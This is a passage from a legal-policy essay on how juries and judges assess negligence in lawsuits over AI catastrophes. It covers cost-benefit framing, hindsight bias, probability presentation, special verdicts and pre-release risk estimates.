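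Showing jurors the arithmetic seems to bring their judgments somewhat closer to the formula. In Jaeger's last experiment, the case stated whether the safer method cost more than it would save and which method a cost-benefit analysis favored. The previous experiment used the same figures without this explanation. With the explanation, the effect of the burden on the average rating rose from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and the effect of probability fell from 1.4 to 0.9. Probability still had more influence than the formula allows, so mistakes in multiplication do not fully explain the ratings. Jaeger cautions that the statement may have hinted at the answer the researcher wanted. In court, the other side's expert would dispute such a statement.

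The way a probability is stated also matters. Hastie and Viscusi cite research finding that people reason better about frequencies than about the chance of a single event. Jaeger describes a product with 100,000 users a year and a design that raises each user's risk of injury by 0.1 percentage points. A defense lawyer would quote the percentage, and a plaintiff's lawyer would say that the design injures 100 more people every year.

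Describing a catastrophic risk in terms of expected deaths can mislead jurors. A one-in-25,000 chance of killing ten million people comes to 400 expected deaths, but no possible outcome involves 400 deaths. An expert could instead ask jurors to imagine 25,000 companies that each skip the precaution, one of which causes a pandemic that kills ten million people. This shows jurors both how rare and how severe the harm is. It also lets them consider how much all 25,000 companies saved, which is easy to miss in a lawsuit about a single company.

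### Separate questions for the jury

A judge can also require a special verdict, in which jurors answer specific questions instead of just naming a winner. In a suit over an AI catastrophe, the questions could cover what precaution the developer did not take, what it would have cost, how much risk reduction a reasonable developer would have expected from it before releasing the model, and whether that developer would have taken it. *Trial Complexity* (1994), a study of real trials by Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod, found that jurors given special verdict forms felt better informed in cases with a lot of evidence, though feeling informed is only a weak sign that their verdicts improved.

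The railroad study suggests that the questions would expose some errors but not hindsight bias. If jurors put the loss at $240,000 and the repair at $2.3 million, no probability would make the repair worth its cost, so a judge would notice the conflict if they had found the railroad negligent on that basis. But a jury that sincerely wrote 59% when it would have written 34% before the accident would give consistent answers that were still wrong.

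Judges can deal with hindsight bias more directly by having jurors decide on breach before they hear how badly anyone was hurt. That could work in a suit by a user injured by bad medical advice, because no juror would have heard of the case, but it would not work after an event that every juror lived through.

### Leaving it to judges

Hastie and Viscusi would have judges decide punitive damages, or would abolish those damages. The Seventh Amendment is an obstacle to giving judges the decision on breach in federal court, because it preserves the right to a jury in most suits for damages. Most states have similar guarantees. Judges can still exclude experts, direct verdicts and reduce excessive awards.

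Judges are also prone to hindsight bias. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). Judges who learned how an appeal had ended were much more likely to say they would have predicted that result. A judge who has lived through a catastrophe knows that it happened, as the jurors do, and an elected state judge also has voters to consider.

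Jaeger has a different objection. The law gives the question of reasonable care to jurors partly so that the answer reflects the community's values, and a judge who decides a case on the Hand formula alone replaces their standard with another. This is a good reason to accept that jurors care about more than cost, but it doesn't justify hindsight bias, which the jurors themselves would presumably regard as a mistake. It also doesn't justify near-identical verdicts for losses that differ a hundredfold, unless people still think the size of the loss is irrelevant after someone points out the difference.

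That leaves evidence from before the accident, which knowledge of the outcome cannot have influenced. If a developer or its insurer estimated before the model's release how much a precaution would reduce the risk, a judge could let jurors see that estimate and tell them to start from it. Hastie and Viscusi think companies should do this kind of analysis and courts should encourage it. But Viscusi's experiments suggest that a developer that did so, and then decided the precaution was not worth its cost, would risk a larger punitive award than one that had written nothing down.
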